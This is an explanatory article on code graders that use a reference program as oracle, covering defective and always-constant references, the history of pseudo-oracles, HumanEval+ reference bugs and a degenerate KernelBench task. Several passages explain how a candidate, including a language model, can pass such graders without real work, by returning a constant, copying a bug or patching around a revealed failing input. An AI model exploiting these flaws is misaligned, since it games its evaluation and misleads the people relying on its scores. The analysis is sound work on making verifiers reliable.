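# Defective Reference Programs as Graders of Code

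## How a reference program grades other programs

A reference program is an implementation of a task whose outputs a grader treats as correct. The grader runs the reference and a second program, the candidate, on the same inputs, and the candidate passes if the outputs match. Programming courses grade students' code this way, as do benchmarks that score code written by language models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can use the same comparison to decide what counts as success.

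The method depends on the reference being correct. If the reference has a bug, a correct candidate fails because its output differs from the reference's on the inputs that trigger the bug, while a candidate with the same bug passes. If the reference returns the same output for every input, a candidate can pass by returning that output without computing anything.

Graders accept this dependence because it saves a great deal of work. Testing a program takes inputs and the right output for each one. Computers can generate inputs easily, but right outputs usually take somebody's time. Software testers call whatever decides the right output the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and they point out that without an automatic one a person has to check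 every output by hand. A reference program is an automatic oracle that supplies the expected output for any input in a single run.

*Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes Questioner, a system that builds a grader for a Java or Kotlin exercise from a description and a reference solution, with no handwritten test cases. One instructor used it to write 771 exercises, most of them at a pace of about one per working day. In spring 2024, Questioner received 851,192 homework and practice submissions, and the median evaluation took 43 milliseconds. Challen and Nordick call the reference solution a "single source of truth". A submission is correct if it reproduces the reference's behaviour and incorrect otherwise, so the reference itself is correct by definition.

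### The grading procedure

Four things need a name. The specification S is the statement of what a program should do, in words, formulas or examples, as distinct from any program that does it. R is the reference program and C the candidate. The input distribution D is the rule for drawing inputs at random, including how likely each input is. Grading then runs as follows:

1. Draw an input x from D.
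2. Run R on x and C on x.
3. Compare the two outputs, either exactly or within a tolerance, which is the largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement.
4. Repeat until there are n comparisons, and accept C only if all of them agree.

This is called fuzz-equivalence grading, after "fuzzing", the practice of testing programs on random inputs. The verifier is the whole grading program, which consists of the inputs, the oracle, the comparison rule and the pass threshold.

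Each step involves a choice. Questioner draws inputs by data type, so a function of three integers gets random triples of integers. Java has 2^96 such triples, far too many to test them all. The inputs also have to be legal. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that a difference between two programs is the strongest evidence when the input meets the task's preconditions and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. For example, if the requirement for a sorting function doesn't cover empty lists, no result on an empty list can count as wrong.

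The tolerance exists because computers round fractional numbers. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can produce results that differ in the last digits. The size of the tolerance is a judgement and varies widely. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) allows 0.000001 for contest problems. This kind of grading is also common for GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench*, a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels, allows 0.01 in both absolute and relative terms.

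KernelBench makes only five comparisons, for speed. Questioner finds its number by experiment. It makes small changes to the reference, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal", to produce wrong programs known as mutants. It then counts how many random inputs it takes to tell every mutant from the reference. For an exercise in checking whether three integers are in increasing order, 21 inputs exposed all nine mutants.

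The verifier never uses the specification S. S affects grades only through the person who wrote R, so any misreading by that person becomes part of the grading standard.

### Verdicts on a single input

On a given input, R and C may each be right or wrong according to the specification. The table shows the result of the comparison in each case.

| Reference R | Candidate C | Outputs | Comparison | Is that the right verdict on C? |
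|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | agree | pass | yes |
| right | right, with a different permissible output | differ | fail | no |
| right | wrong | differ | fail | yes |
| wrong | right | differ | fail | no |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | agree | pass | no |
| wrong | wrong in another way | differ | fail | yes, by accident |

The verifier has access only to the column headed "Outputs". Barr and colleagues describe a ground-truth oracle, which always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. A failed comparison therefore shows that R and C differ, but deciding which is wrong, if either is, takes a further step.

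The verifier can make two kinds of mistake about a candidate as a whole. A false negative is a correct candidate that the verifier rejects. Because all comparisons must agree, a mistaken mismatch on one input is enough to cause this. A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes the false positive as A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, where A is acceptance and T is true correctness. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so a single "accuracy" figure can hide a high value of either.

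The case in the second row of the table can occur even when the reference has no bug. If a task asks for any shortest route between two points and there are three, a reference that returns one of them will fail candidates that return another. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends that evaluators distinguish between divergence and established incorrectness. A custom comparison rule that checks whether the route is valid and has the right length removes the problem.

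No comparison rule helps in the fifth row, where both programs are wrong in the same way, because there is no difference to find. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) documents such a case. Language-model agents had written an interpreter for RISC-V machine code and a translator from RISC-V into another formal language, and the project continually compared the two. Both programs decoded the multiply instruction as addition, so every comparison agreed, and a manual audit eventually found the fault. The project then planted the same six misreadings in both programs, such as decoding subtraction as addition. The comparison detected none of them, while a simulator with a separate origin detected all six.

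Such coincidences are more likely than they sound. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that two artefacts based on the same interpretation of a requirement fail on the same inputs. Having someone else write the second artefact helps only if that person does not pick up the misreading, for example from the first author's code. *RENESIS* (2026), on software for circuit design, describes a port that had to match its reference to the last bit. The paper acknowledges that this match cannot reveal an error common to both and adds brute-force checks, which are feasible only for small instances.

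### A median function with one bug

Suppose the task is to compute the median of a list of numbers. The specification defines the median as the middle value of the sorted list or, if the length is even, the mean of the two middle values. The reference program is correct except when a list has exactly two elements, where it returns the larger one. For [3, 7], it returns 7 instead of 5.

If the grader draws list lengths uniformly from 1 to 100 and fills the lists with distinct values, R is wrong on 1% of inputs, because it fails on lists of length 2. R is a defective reference, meaning a reference program whose output contradicts the specification on some inputs.

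A correct candidate agrees with R on the 99% of lists that R handles correctly. It passes one comparison with probability 0.99 and n independent comparisons with probability 0.99^n, which is about 37% for 100 tests. A candidate that copies R's bug agrees with R on every list, so it always passes.

With a correct reference, the correct candidate always passes, and the candidate with the two-element bug now differs from the reference on that same 1%. The table gives the chance of acceptance in each case.

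| Tests | Defective reference: correct candidate | Defective reference: candidate with the same bug | Correct reference: correct candidate | Correct reference: candidate with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 100% | 100% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 100% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 100% | 100% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 100% | 100% | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100% | 100% | 0.004% |

With a correct reference, more tests only help. A candidate that is wrong on a share p of inputs slips past one test with probability 1 − p and past n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, so the verifier catches it with probability

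1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) applies the formula to intermittent bugs. If a test fails 10% of the time, five runs have a 41% chance of showing at least one failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, estimate that a program that fails on one input in ten thousand takes many thousands of runs to show even one failure. By the formula, a 50% chance of seeing one takes 6,932 runs, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000.

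When the reference is the defective median, the same arithmetic works against the correct candidate. The general form replaces p with the share of inputs on which R and C give different outputs, either because exactly one of them is wrong or because they are wrong in different ways. More tests make the verifier more likely to find a difference from R, even when the only difference is that the candidate lacks R's bug. If a grader's author notices that five tests are too few and raises the number to 1,000, the grader goes from rejecting one correct median in twenty to rejecting practically all of them.

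An obvious remedy is to lower the pass threshold, but this also lets more faulty programs pass. If the verifier accepts any candidate that agrees with the reference on at least 95 of 100 lists, the correct median passes more than 99.9% of the time, and so does a copy of the bug. A candidate that is wrong only on lists of exactly three elements, and so would differ from a correct reference on 1% of inputs, also passes almost always.

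The damage the bug does also depends on D. If list lengths run from 1 to 10, R is wrong on 10% of inputs, and a correct candidate has about 3 chances in 100,000 of passing 100 tests. If they run from 1 to 1,000, the same R is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and a correct candidate passes all 100 tests about 90% of the time. Ray and Thakkar therefore distinguish the set of inputs on which a program fails from that set's weight under the distribution in use. One failing input proves that the set is not empty, but it doesn't show how much weight the set has.

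The 37% figure applies when the grader generates new random lists for every candidate. Many graders instead reuse one fixed sequence of inputs, as Questioner does for reproducibility, so chance matters only when that sequence is generated. If the sequence contains a two-element list, every correct candidate fails on every attempt; otherwise, the tests never expose the bug.

Rejections of correct programs therefore tend to cluster by task. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) report such a cluster from their audit of AtCoder, a programming-contest site. Their oracle was the agreement of eight accepted solutions per problem, which is more cautious than a single reference. Using this oracle, one coding agent's tests produced 729 repeatable findings against submissions that the site had accepted. In 125 of these, the oracle disagreed with a vote among a larger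 sample of accepted programs, and 123 of the 125 came from one problem. Another 15 findings were discarded because the outputs differed only by rounding.

Two routine checks miss the median bug. In the calibration run, the grader's author puts the reference, R, through the verifier to confirm that it passes, which it always does because the verifier compares R with itself. In the search for mutants, a small change to R that happened to fix the two-element case would count as a wrong program, and the verifier's rejection of it would count as evidence that the verifier is accurate.

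### References with a constant output

A degenerate reference is a reference program whose output is constant, or nearly constant, over the inputs used for grading, whether or not it is defective. The median function above is defective but not degenerate, because its output varies from list to list. A correct primality test is degenerate if the grader runs it only on even numbers greater than 2, since the right answer is always "no".

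Suppose R returns the value k on every input that D can produce. A candidate that ignores its input and returns k differs from R on none of these inputs, so its chance of passing n tests is (1 − 0)^n, which is 1 for every n. An always-pass oracle is an oracle and a comparison rule that together accept candidates that do no relevant work.

R need not be exactly constant. If its outputs all lie between 0.001 and 0.009 and the tolerance is 0.01, a candidate that returns 0.005 passes without computing anything. If R departs from k on a small share of inputs, that share takes the place of p in the detection formula. Challen and Nordick discuss an exercise like this, in which a function returns "true" for 88 and 888 and "false" for all other numbers. If every Java integer were equally likely, a random draw would produce 88 or 888 about once in two billion tries, and until then a candidate that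 always returns "false" would pass. Questioner detects the problem because some of its mutants survive, and the exercise's author has to add the two numbers to the inputs.

Even when a program can behave in many ways, the test inputs can make its outputs too uniform. In *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, the early tests of arithmetic instructions used zeros as operands. Two instructions for shifting bits to the right both return zero when they start from zero, so the tests missed planted faults that swapped one for the other until the project changed the operands.

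A reference program that is correct but always gives the same output never rejects correct work for that reason. People who did the task properly therefore have nothing to complain about, and the fault shows only if somebody submits an empty program or looks at the outputs.

### Visible and hidden references

The consequences of a bug in the reference depend on whether the person or language model writing the candidate can see the reference.

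*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a visible reference. It gives the model PyTorch reference code, and the model has to return a faster version with matching outputs. Anyone who translates such code line by line can copy a bug without noticing it. Someone who notices the bug can keep it or repair it. In the median example with 100 tests, a program that keeps the bug is certain to pass, while one that repairs it passes 37% of the time.

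Whether a reference program is defective depends on what the task asks for. If the only instruction is to match the given code, that code is the specification, so it cannot be defective. A reference is defective only if it contradicts a separate statement, such as a formula, a documentation page or a sentence asking for the median. Many tasks supply both a statement and a program but no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

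When the reference is hidden, a program's author works from the description alone. This makes a bug in the reference harder to copy, though a natural misreading of the description may still lead to the same one. But correct programs that disagree with the reference fail without explanation. If a correct median function is rejected, its author starts looking for a mistake that is not there. Some graders report the failing input, which makes the search easier. For exercises in which a program keeps state between calls, Questioner shows the whole sequence of calls that ended in a failure. But a report that the expected answer for [3, 7] is 7 also reveals the bug, and the author can then turn the rejection into a pass by adding one line of code for two-element lists.

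Xie and colleagues take a middle approach. Their agents see one accepted solution while writing tests, and that solution is also one of eight that decide the expected output by majority. An agent can tune its tests to the solution it has seen, but errors unique to that solution do not determine the expected output.

Experience with hidden references is somewhat reassuring. Challen and Nordick report that senior course staff compare each new quiz description with its solution several days ahead, and that in hundreds of new quiz questions since 2020 they have never had to drop one because the grader was inaccurate. The exercises are short and several people read each one, which is more care than a benchmark with thousands of tasks is likely to get. The record is also better evidence about false negatives than about false positives because, as Challen and Nordick observe, students complain loudly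 when the grader rejects code they believe is correct but tend to be quieter when it accepts code that is wrong.

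## 1980s to 2024: from the oracle problem in software testing to wrong reference solutions in code benchmarks

Software testers described this dependence on a second program decades before anyone used one to grade language models. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right outputs would take too much effort. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. Many useful programs have it, because people usually write a program to get answers they don't already have. An engineer who writes a program to calculate the stress in a bridge under a million combinations of load has no list of right answers to check the output against.

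Weyuker discussed one remedy, the pseudo-oracle, which is a separately written program that takes the same input as the program under test so that a tester can compare the two outputs. It is called "pseudo" because the second program is no more certain to be correct than the first.

A grader's reference program is a pseudo-oracle whose output nobody questions. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes an oracle as a tool that helps somebody decide whether a program passed. Such a tool can lead to the same false positives and false negatives as an automatic grader, but a tester who suspects a wrong result can investigate it.

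### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If a pseudo-oracle agrees with the program under test, the tester has some reason to trust both. How much depends on how often two separately written programs make the same mistake. By the 1980s, engineers were building systems whose safety also depended on this rate. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the majority output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

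Some engineers also proposed testing programs with little effort by running two versions on many inputs and taking the output as correct whenever the two agreed. They reasoned that both versions were unlikely to contain the same fault. Researchers had used this method in two earlier experiments, so they could not have noticed an error common to both versions.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results along the way.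 Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random tests, using fifteen computers between May and September 1984. To decide which programs had failed, they used a 28th version as their oracle. This "gold" program had already been through several million tests and a detailed review. They could not have detected an error common to all 28 versions, but they point out that such an error would only have strengthened their conclusion.

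Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. The worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if programs with the same individual failure rates failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when the expected number was less than one. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

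Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million tests. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If the failures had been independent, the overlap would have been about 0.3 tests. If a grader had used version 20 as the reference for judging version 8, the candidate would have been right and the reference wrong on 613 inputs. The reference was never right on an input where the candidate was wrong, so it would have been wrong every time the two disagreed.

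Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from the gold program's. Two programs could therefore fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and comparing those outputs would have shown a difference. This makes the 1,255 tests an upper bound on the cases in which a wrong answer could have passed because the programs agreed.

Correlated failures make agreement between programs weaker evidence that their output is correct. Suppose two programs are each wrong on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are wrong on one input in a million, so an output they agree on is about a thousand times less likely to be wrong than the output of either alone. But if, whenever one fails, the other gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time, an agreed output is wrong about once in 2,900 inputs, which is less than a threefold improvement. That 35% is roughly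 the share of version 20's failures that coincided with failures of version 3. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* states that redundancy is effective to the degree that design faults show up as independent failures.

The common faults came from ordinary gaps in knowledge. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent for the angles in question, but the cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so a limited-precision comparison can treat two different angles as equal. More than one programmer, asked to check whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot 180. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those.

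Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and about half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. They offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Or unusual mistakes may be easier to catch, so the common ones remain after debugging. The second explanation would be a problem for any heavily tested reference program, because its remaining bugs would be the ones that candidates are most likely to have too.

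They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. Their result came from one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also produced several of the common faults. N versions cost about N times as much as one, so for a long time the question mattered little outside safety-critical systems. Language models have removed much of that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again.

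### Differences between compilers

Testers can also use disagreement between programs, and this depends less on the programs being independent. Differential testing feeds the same generated input to several comparable programs and looks for one whose result differs. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described how he and his colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation used randomly generated C programs to test C compilers, which translate C into machine code. If the same program printed different numbers when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler might have a bug.

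McKeeman's "might" is needed because the C standard leaves some matters to the compiler, so two correct compilers can produce different results, for example when a program shifts a number by more bits than it has. Whenever a difference appeared, his system regenerated the test program with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the case if a check found a violation of the standard.

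The surviving programs were typically 500 to 600 lines of meaningless code that no developer would want to read. A second program shortened them by trying 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and keeping a change only if the problem remained. This often took 10,000 compilations or more and left a few lines. A person then decided from these lines whether the compiler under test was at fault.

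That last step was necessary because most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers. If Digital had scored its own compiler by counting mismatches with the others, most of the mismatches counted against it would have come from other companies' bugs. McKeeman did suggest a score of this kind, in which a majority vote among competing compilers decides which ones failed, but he allowed the developers of a failing compiler to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

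Yang, Chen and colleagues extended the method in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) with Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid the constructs the standard leaves undefined. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its variables, so a difference anywhere in the calculation is likely to show up. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

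In all their testing, they also never saw a majority of compilers give the same wrong answer, and they would have noticed because they examined failing programs by hand. This is compatible with the finding of Knight and Leveson, who had warned that their result might not apply to other programs. C compilers are large, mature products from separate organisations, and they had been in use for years before Csmith tested them. A vote among them is better evidence than a vote among short programs that students wrote for the same exercise, but researchers could only learn this by checking the cases individually.

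### Checks that need no reference

In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which doesn't require a second program. It checks whether a program's output changes as expected when its input changes in a known way. The tester needs to know how the two outputs should be related, but not the right output for either input.

The median function from the previous section is correct except on lists of two elements, where it returns the larger one instead of the mean. The table applies three relations to it and to a function that always returns 0.

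| Change to the list | What the median must do | Median with the two-element bug | Function that always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order | stay the same | passes | passes |
| Add 10 to every number | rise by 10 | passes | fails |
| Change the sign of every number | change its sign | fails | passes |

Changing the signs of the inputs exposes the bug. The function returns 7 for [3, 7], so it should return −7 for [−3, −7], but it returns −3, the larger of the two numbers. The tester finds the bug without working out that the median of [3, 7] is 5.

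A violated relation is stronger evidence of an error in the program under test than a mismatch between two programs. If the relation follows from the specification, the program must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs, whereas a mismatch could come from an error in either program. Passing is weaker evidence, since a program that returns the mean of the list instead of the median satisfies all three relations on every list. Someone also has to devise relations for each task, which is much more work than supplying one solution and running it. Benchmarks for language models mostly used a supplied solution instead.

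### Wrong reference solutions in HumanEval

OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021, and it became one of the most widely used benchmarks for code written by language models. Each of its 164 tasks gives the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model has to write the rest. The function counts as correct if it passes the task's handwritten tests, which average 9.6 per task. Each task also comes with a reference solution, but it had little influence on the grades at first because only four tasks compared the model's function with the reference on random inputs.

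Handwritten tests missed many mistakes because there were too few of them. In one task, the model had to write a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's function passed every test even though it sorted the elements and then converted the result into a set, which doesn't keep the order.

To find such errors, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built EvalPlus, which adds test inputs automatically. ChatGPT first reads the reference solution and some existing inputs and proposes about 30 new ones, aimed at difficult cases. EvalPlus then alters these according to their type. It changes a whole number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or deletes or duplicates part of a string, then alters the results again. This ran for up to an hour per task and produced around 1,000 new inputs for each. For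 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also specified by hand which inputs are legal, so that the system could discard the others. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average, about 80 times as many as the original.

Working out 764 right answers by hand for each of 164 tasks is impractical, so the reference solution has to supply them. For most of the 26 models, Liu and colleagues drew 200 programs per task at each of four settings, or 131,200 programs per model. That is too many for anyone to investigate the mismatches as McKeeman did, so the reference's output has to be treated as correct, and any bug in the reference affects the scores.

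Liu and colleagues therefore checked the references and found defects in 18 of them, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The slow programs still compute what their descriptions specify, so only 15 references, or about 9%, are defective in the sense used here. That is still a high rate for short functions in a popular benchmark that had been public for about two years.

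They found the defects with a pseudo-oracle in Weyuker's sense. They wrote their own solution to every task, ran it against the original on the generated inputs, and looked into the differences. Any misreading they shared with the original author therefore remains in the reference solutions.

The reference solution for Task 124, which decides whether a date is valid, has an operator-precedence bug. One line is meant to reject a day below 1 or above 30 in April, June, September or November. In Python, however, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so without brackets the line rejects a day below 1 only in those four months, but a day above 30 in any month. For example, 31 December 1999 passes the check for 31-day months but fails this one. The reference therefore rejects the last day of all seven 31-day months.

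None of HumanEval's own tests exposed this bug, so it was harmless for two years, but with more inputs it would have caused correct candidates to fail. At least 7 of the 366 possible days of the year trigger it. If a grader drew valid dates at random, with every day equally likely, a correct function would pass 100 tests at most 14% of the time, and 764 tests less than once in a million attempts. If Liu and colleagues had added the inputs but kept the original reference solutions, the extra tests would have made the grades for this task less accurate. They re-implemented and tested all 164 reference solutions.

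Scores fell considerably under the new tests. The figures below are from 2023 and show the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34B) | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34B) | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| StarCoder (15B) | 34.1 | 29.3 |

For GPT-4, the difference is 20 of 164 tasks. The models' ranking also changed. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder and beat Phind on the original tests, but fell behind both on the extended ones. These models differ by only a few tasks, so the new ranking is less certain than the overall drop in scores.

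Liu and colleagues also used mutants, the slightly altered copies of a reference described in the previous section, to decide how many tests are enough. They cut the 764 tests to about 11 per task that still caught every mutant the full set had caught. But GPT-4 scored 82.9% on this selection, because 11 of the 20 wrong solutions that the full set had exposed now passed. A selection based on wrong programs written by other models exposed more of them, lowering the score to 78.7% with about 14 tests per task. A grader that catches every mutant may still miss many real mistakes, which evidently differ from alterations such as a changed comparison sign.

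Correcting one version of a benchmark does not correct the versions derived from it. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) traced more than a dozen benchmarks derived from HumanEval, including translations into other programming languages and, in one case, into 204 human languages. They found that the multilingual versions had copied the original's errors. They also say that the versions with added tests computed the expected outputs from the original incorrect solutions. This conflicts with the first-hand account of Liu and colleagues, who say they re-implemented every reference solution for HumanEval+. Their account is the better evidence, though the criticism may well hold for another extended version on the list.

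Koohestani and colleagues also point to an error in the description of Task 47, which gives 15 as the median of [−10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. The two middle values are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. When they asked ChatGPT for the median of that list in December 2023, it answered 15, which they take as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark during training. If so, errors in a benchmark can reach a model through text on the internet, without any grader running.

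Their corrected version, HumanEvalNext, lowered the scores of ten open models by 31% on average compared with HumanEval, and by 20% compared with HumanEval+. They also deliberately made it harder than the original, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone. By then, recent models were scoring close to 100% on the original, so it was no longer informative.

### Agreement among accepted solutions

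Programming contests offer an alternative to a single reference solution, because the contest site has already accepted many solutions to each problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind used these solutions to build tests for CodeContests, the dataset behind its contest-solving system AlphaCode. DeepMind made new inputs by altering existing ones, ran 30 accepted solutions on each, and kept an input only if all 30 gave the same output, which then served as the correct answer.

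Li and colleagues checked by hand a sample of model-written programs that had passed the tests, and found that 62% of those that passed the original tests were wrong, compared with 4% of those that passed the extended tests. They also required every problem in their evaluation sets to have tests with at least two different outputs, so that a program that always prints "YES" could not pass.

Requiring 30 programs to agree protects well against one author's isolated mistakes, because a bug like the one in task 124 would have to appear in all 30 to produce a wrong expected output. The rule does not catch the errors that Knight and Leveson found, where many people go wrong at the same point. Contest solutions can also share errors for two other reasons. Contestants read each other's code and published explanations, and every accepted solution to a problem has passed the same official tests. Any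 remaining bugs therefore affect only inputs that those tests miss, which are the inputs that an extended test set is supposed to add.

The rule also discards useful inputs, which is harder to notice because they leave no trace. If 29 solutions are right on an input and one is wrong, the input is discarded, even though it exposes a real bug that the contest site missed. Suppose 5% of the accepted solutions have a certain bug. A random selection of 30 then has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of containing none of them. Otherwise, every input that triggers the bug is lost. If 10% have the bug, the chance of keeping those inputs falls to 4%. The new tests thus tend to miss the subtle mistakes that are most common among programmers, and a candidate that makes one of them is likely to pass. The rule also discards inputs with several permissible answers, but that loss is harmless.

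Bugs in accepted solutions are not rare. A 2023 study found 3,440 in human-written programs that online judges had accepted as correct.

### Later test generation

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, a system for finding those bugs in programs that pass all existing tests. A language model reads the program and the task description and writes several repaired versions. The system drops any version that fails the existing tests, then runs the rest and the original on new inputs.

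If any repaired version disagrees with the original program, TrickCatcher takes the most frequent output among the dissenting versions as correct, instead of using the usual majority vote. It does this because a model that has just read a buggy program often copies the bug. One contest task, for example, asks whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The buggy program only checks whether they add up to 17, so it outputs "yes" for 5, 4 and 8. If three of four repaired versions keep the sum check and the fourth compares the sorted numbers, a majority vote would wrongly give "yes", while TrickCatcher would choose the fourth version's "no".

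However, a single badly repaired version can raise an alarm about a correct program. Across three collections of buggy programs, TrickCatcher reached F1 scores between 41% and 51%, compared with 25% to 36% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of bugs found, so even TrickCatcher's scores reflect many false alarms, missed bugs, or both. When a language model wrote test inputs directly from the task's constraints, 40% were illegal, so TrickCatcher instead has the model write a small program that generates them. The evaluation relied on a canonical program for each task to decide which alarms were justified.

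In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, by submitting language models' programs that had passed them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. LiveCodeBench creates its tests by the now-standard method of generating many inputs and computing the outputs with a reference solution.

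More inputs of the same kind did not solve this. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong submissions each, and measured how many of the wrong submissions a growing number of random tests could expose. The curve rose quickly and then flattened out well below 100%. They explain this by the overlap between tests, and give an approximate ceiling of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ),

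where p is the average chance that one test exposes a wrong program and ρ measures how strongly the successes of different tests go together. If p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.05, for instance, the ceiling is about 88%, however many tests there are.

The formula in the previous section had no such ceiling because it described a single wrong program that fails on a fixed share of inputs, which enough independent tests will always find. In practice, some wrong programs fail on a tenth of all random inputs, while others fail only on an arrangement that a random generator almost never produces. Tests easily catch the first kind, so they mostly catch the same programs. They almost never catch the second kind, which causes the ceiling.

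Ma and colleagues built SAGA to reach that part. In SAGA, a language model compares correct human solutions with rejected ones and writes programs that generate inputs aimed at the differences. Its tests exposed 90.6% of the wrong submissions, but they exposed every known wrong submission for only 32.6% of the problems, because each problem had dozens of submissions and a single miss kept it out of that count. The second figure is more relevant for training, where a model that tries many times needs only one wrong program to get past the tests.

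Ma and colleagues also compared the tests that each wrong program failed and found that language models' errors were much more alike than people's. Tests that a model designs to catch its own typical mistakes therefore miss many human ones. The similarity also suggests that programs by similar models are poor pseudo-oracles for one another, which matters for later attempts to settle disputes with a reference solution by counting how many AI-written candidates agree.

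SAGA improves the test inputs but not the oracle, since a reference solution still computes every expected output. Ma and colleagues define a wrong program as one whose output differs from that solution's on some input, so a correct program counts as wrong whenever a bug makes the reference output incorrect.

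## 2025: reference programs that return the same output for every input

The wrong reference solutions in HumanEval were found because their outputs differed from those of correct programs. A degenerate reference, which returns the same output for every input, can stay in use longer because correct programs match its output.

Clear examples come from KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs mentioned earlier. Its first three levels contain 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, Level 2 has 100 chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. A fourth level contains 20 larger language models, but the KernelBench paper does not evaluate anything on it.

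The reference programs use PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The model receives the reference and the code that generates the test inputs. It often writes the replacement in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its processors. If the outputs match, the replacement's score is its speedup, the reference's running time divided by the replacement's.

The chains in Level 2 are meant to test fusion, which means writing one program that carries out several operations on each number before storing it. Fusion can save time because PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time, writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back for the next operation. But if a chain always gives the same output, a model can skip it, which is usually much faster than fusion.

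### Problem 80, line by line

Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, an online collection of GPU programs that language models wrote, reproduces the source code of problem 80 in Level 2. The input is a table of random numbers with 128 rows and 512 columns. The program has four steps:

1. It multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a bias to each column. The result has 128 rows and 1,024 columns and takes about 67 million multiplications.
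2. It replaces each row with the row's largest entry, which leaves 128 rows and one column.
3. It subtracts the row's mean from each entry. Each row now has a single entry m, and the mean of one number is the number itself, so the result is m − m = 0.
4. It applies GELU, a function common in neural networks. GELU(x) is x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so GELU(0) = 0 × 0.5 = 0.

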